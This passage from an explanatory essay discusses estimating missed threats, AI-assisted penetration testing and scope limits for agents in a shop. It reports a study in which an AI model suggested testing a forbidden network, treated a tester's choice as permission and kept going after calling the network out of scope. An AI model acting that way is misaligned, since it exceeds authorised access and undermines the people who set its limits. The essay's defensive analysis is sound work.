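The two teams of car-industry experts did list threats, and for them the formula gives a total of 12 × 13 / 6 = 26, compared with the 19 they found between them. With numbers this small, one more match would have lowered the estimate to about 22. The shop could use the method as a warning, because two teams whose lists hardly overlap have probably both missed a lot. A large overlap is weaker evidence that they have missed little, since the teams may share blind spots.

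Using different kinds of team is useful even if one performs much better. The unassisted group made 16 findings that the assisted group missed, including ten of high severity and one critical.

### Testing, and defences that don't need the attack's name

Testing can show that an assumption is false, but finding nothing new doesn't show that the list is complete. Even a long report can make a test look more thorough than it was. The agent that Yu and colleagues ran alone made 22 valid findings, more than most of the unassisted testers, but it never got into the internal networks. The shop should therefore ask testers which parts of the system they reached and what they found.

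Testing also creates threats. Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers tried to test something outside the permitted scope, compared with 2 of the 20 unassisted testers. The assisted group made 505 such attempts, although four people accounted for 87% of them, and the unassisted group made 8. In one case, the model suggested testing a forbidden network and treated the tester's selection of that option as permission. It continued even after identifying the network as out of scope. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope with technical controls, such as restrictions on network access, instead of relying on instructions or human supervision.

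A network block works whether the cause is a tester's slip, a model's mistake or a planted instruction, so nobody has to predict the cause. Similarly, if the shop's payment software caps refunds at £2,000 a day, the shop can't lose more than that per day through the refund interface, even to an attack no one has imagined. Keeping copies of the case record where the agents can't reach them protects against fires, mistaken deletions and hostile agents.

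An attacker could use up the daily limit and keep honest customers waiting, so the shop would need a person who can approve more. A limit on money also doesn't protect privacy, and the shop can't take back an address once it has leaked. Limiting how many customers' records an agent can open in an hour would at least make a leak smaller.

Permissions can have built-in limits too. In the design that Zou and colleagues propose, an agent's developer signs a statement of the maximum permissions the agent can have. The company that runs the agent can narrow those permissions but can't widen them, and the same holds at each later stage. A badly configured policy therefore can't give an agent a power that an earlier stage withheld. The proposal doesn't yet have detailed proofs or performance tests. It also wouldn't stop the policy agent from reporting a false rule about kettles, since reporting rules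 is the job the shop gave it.
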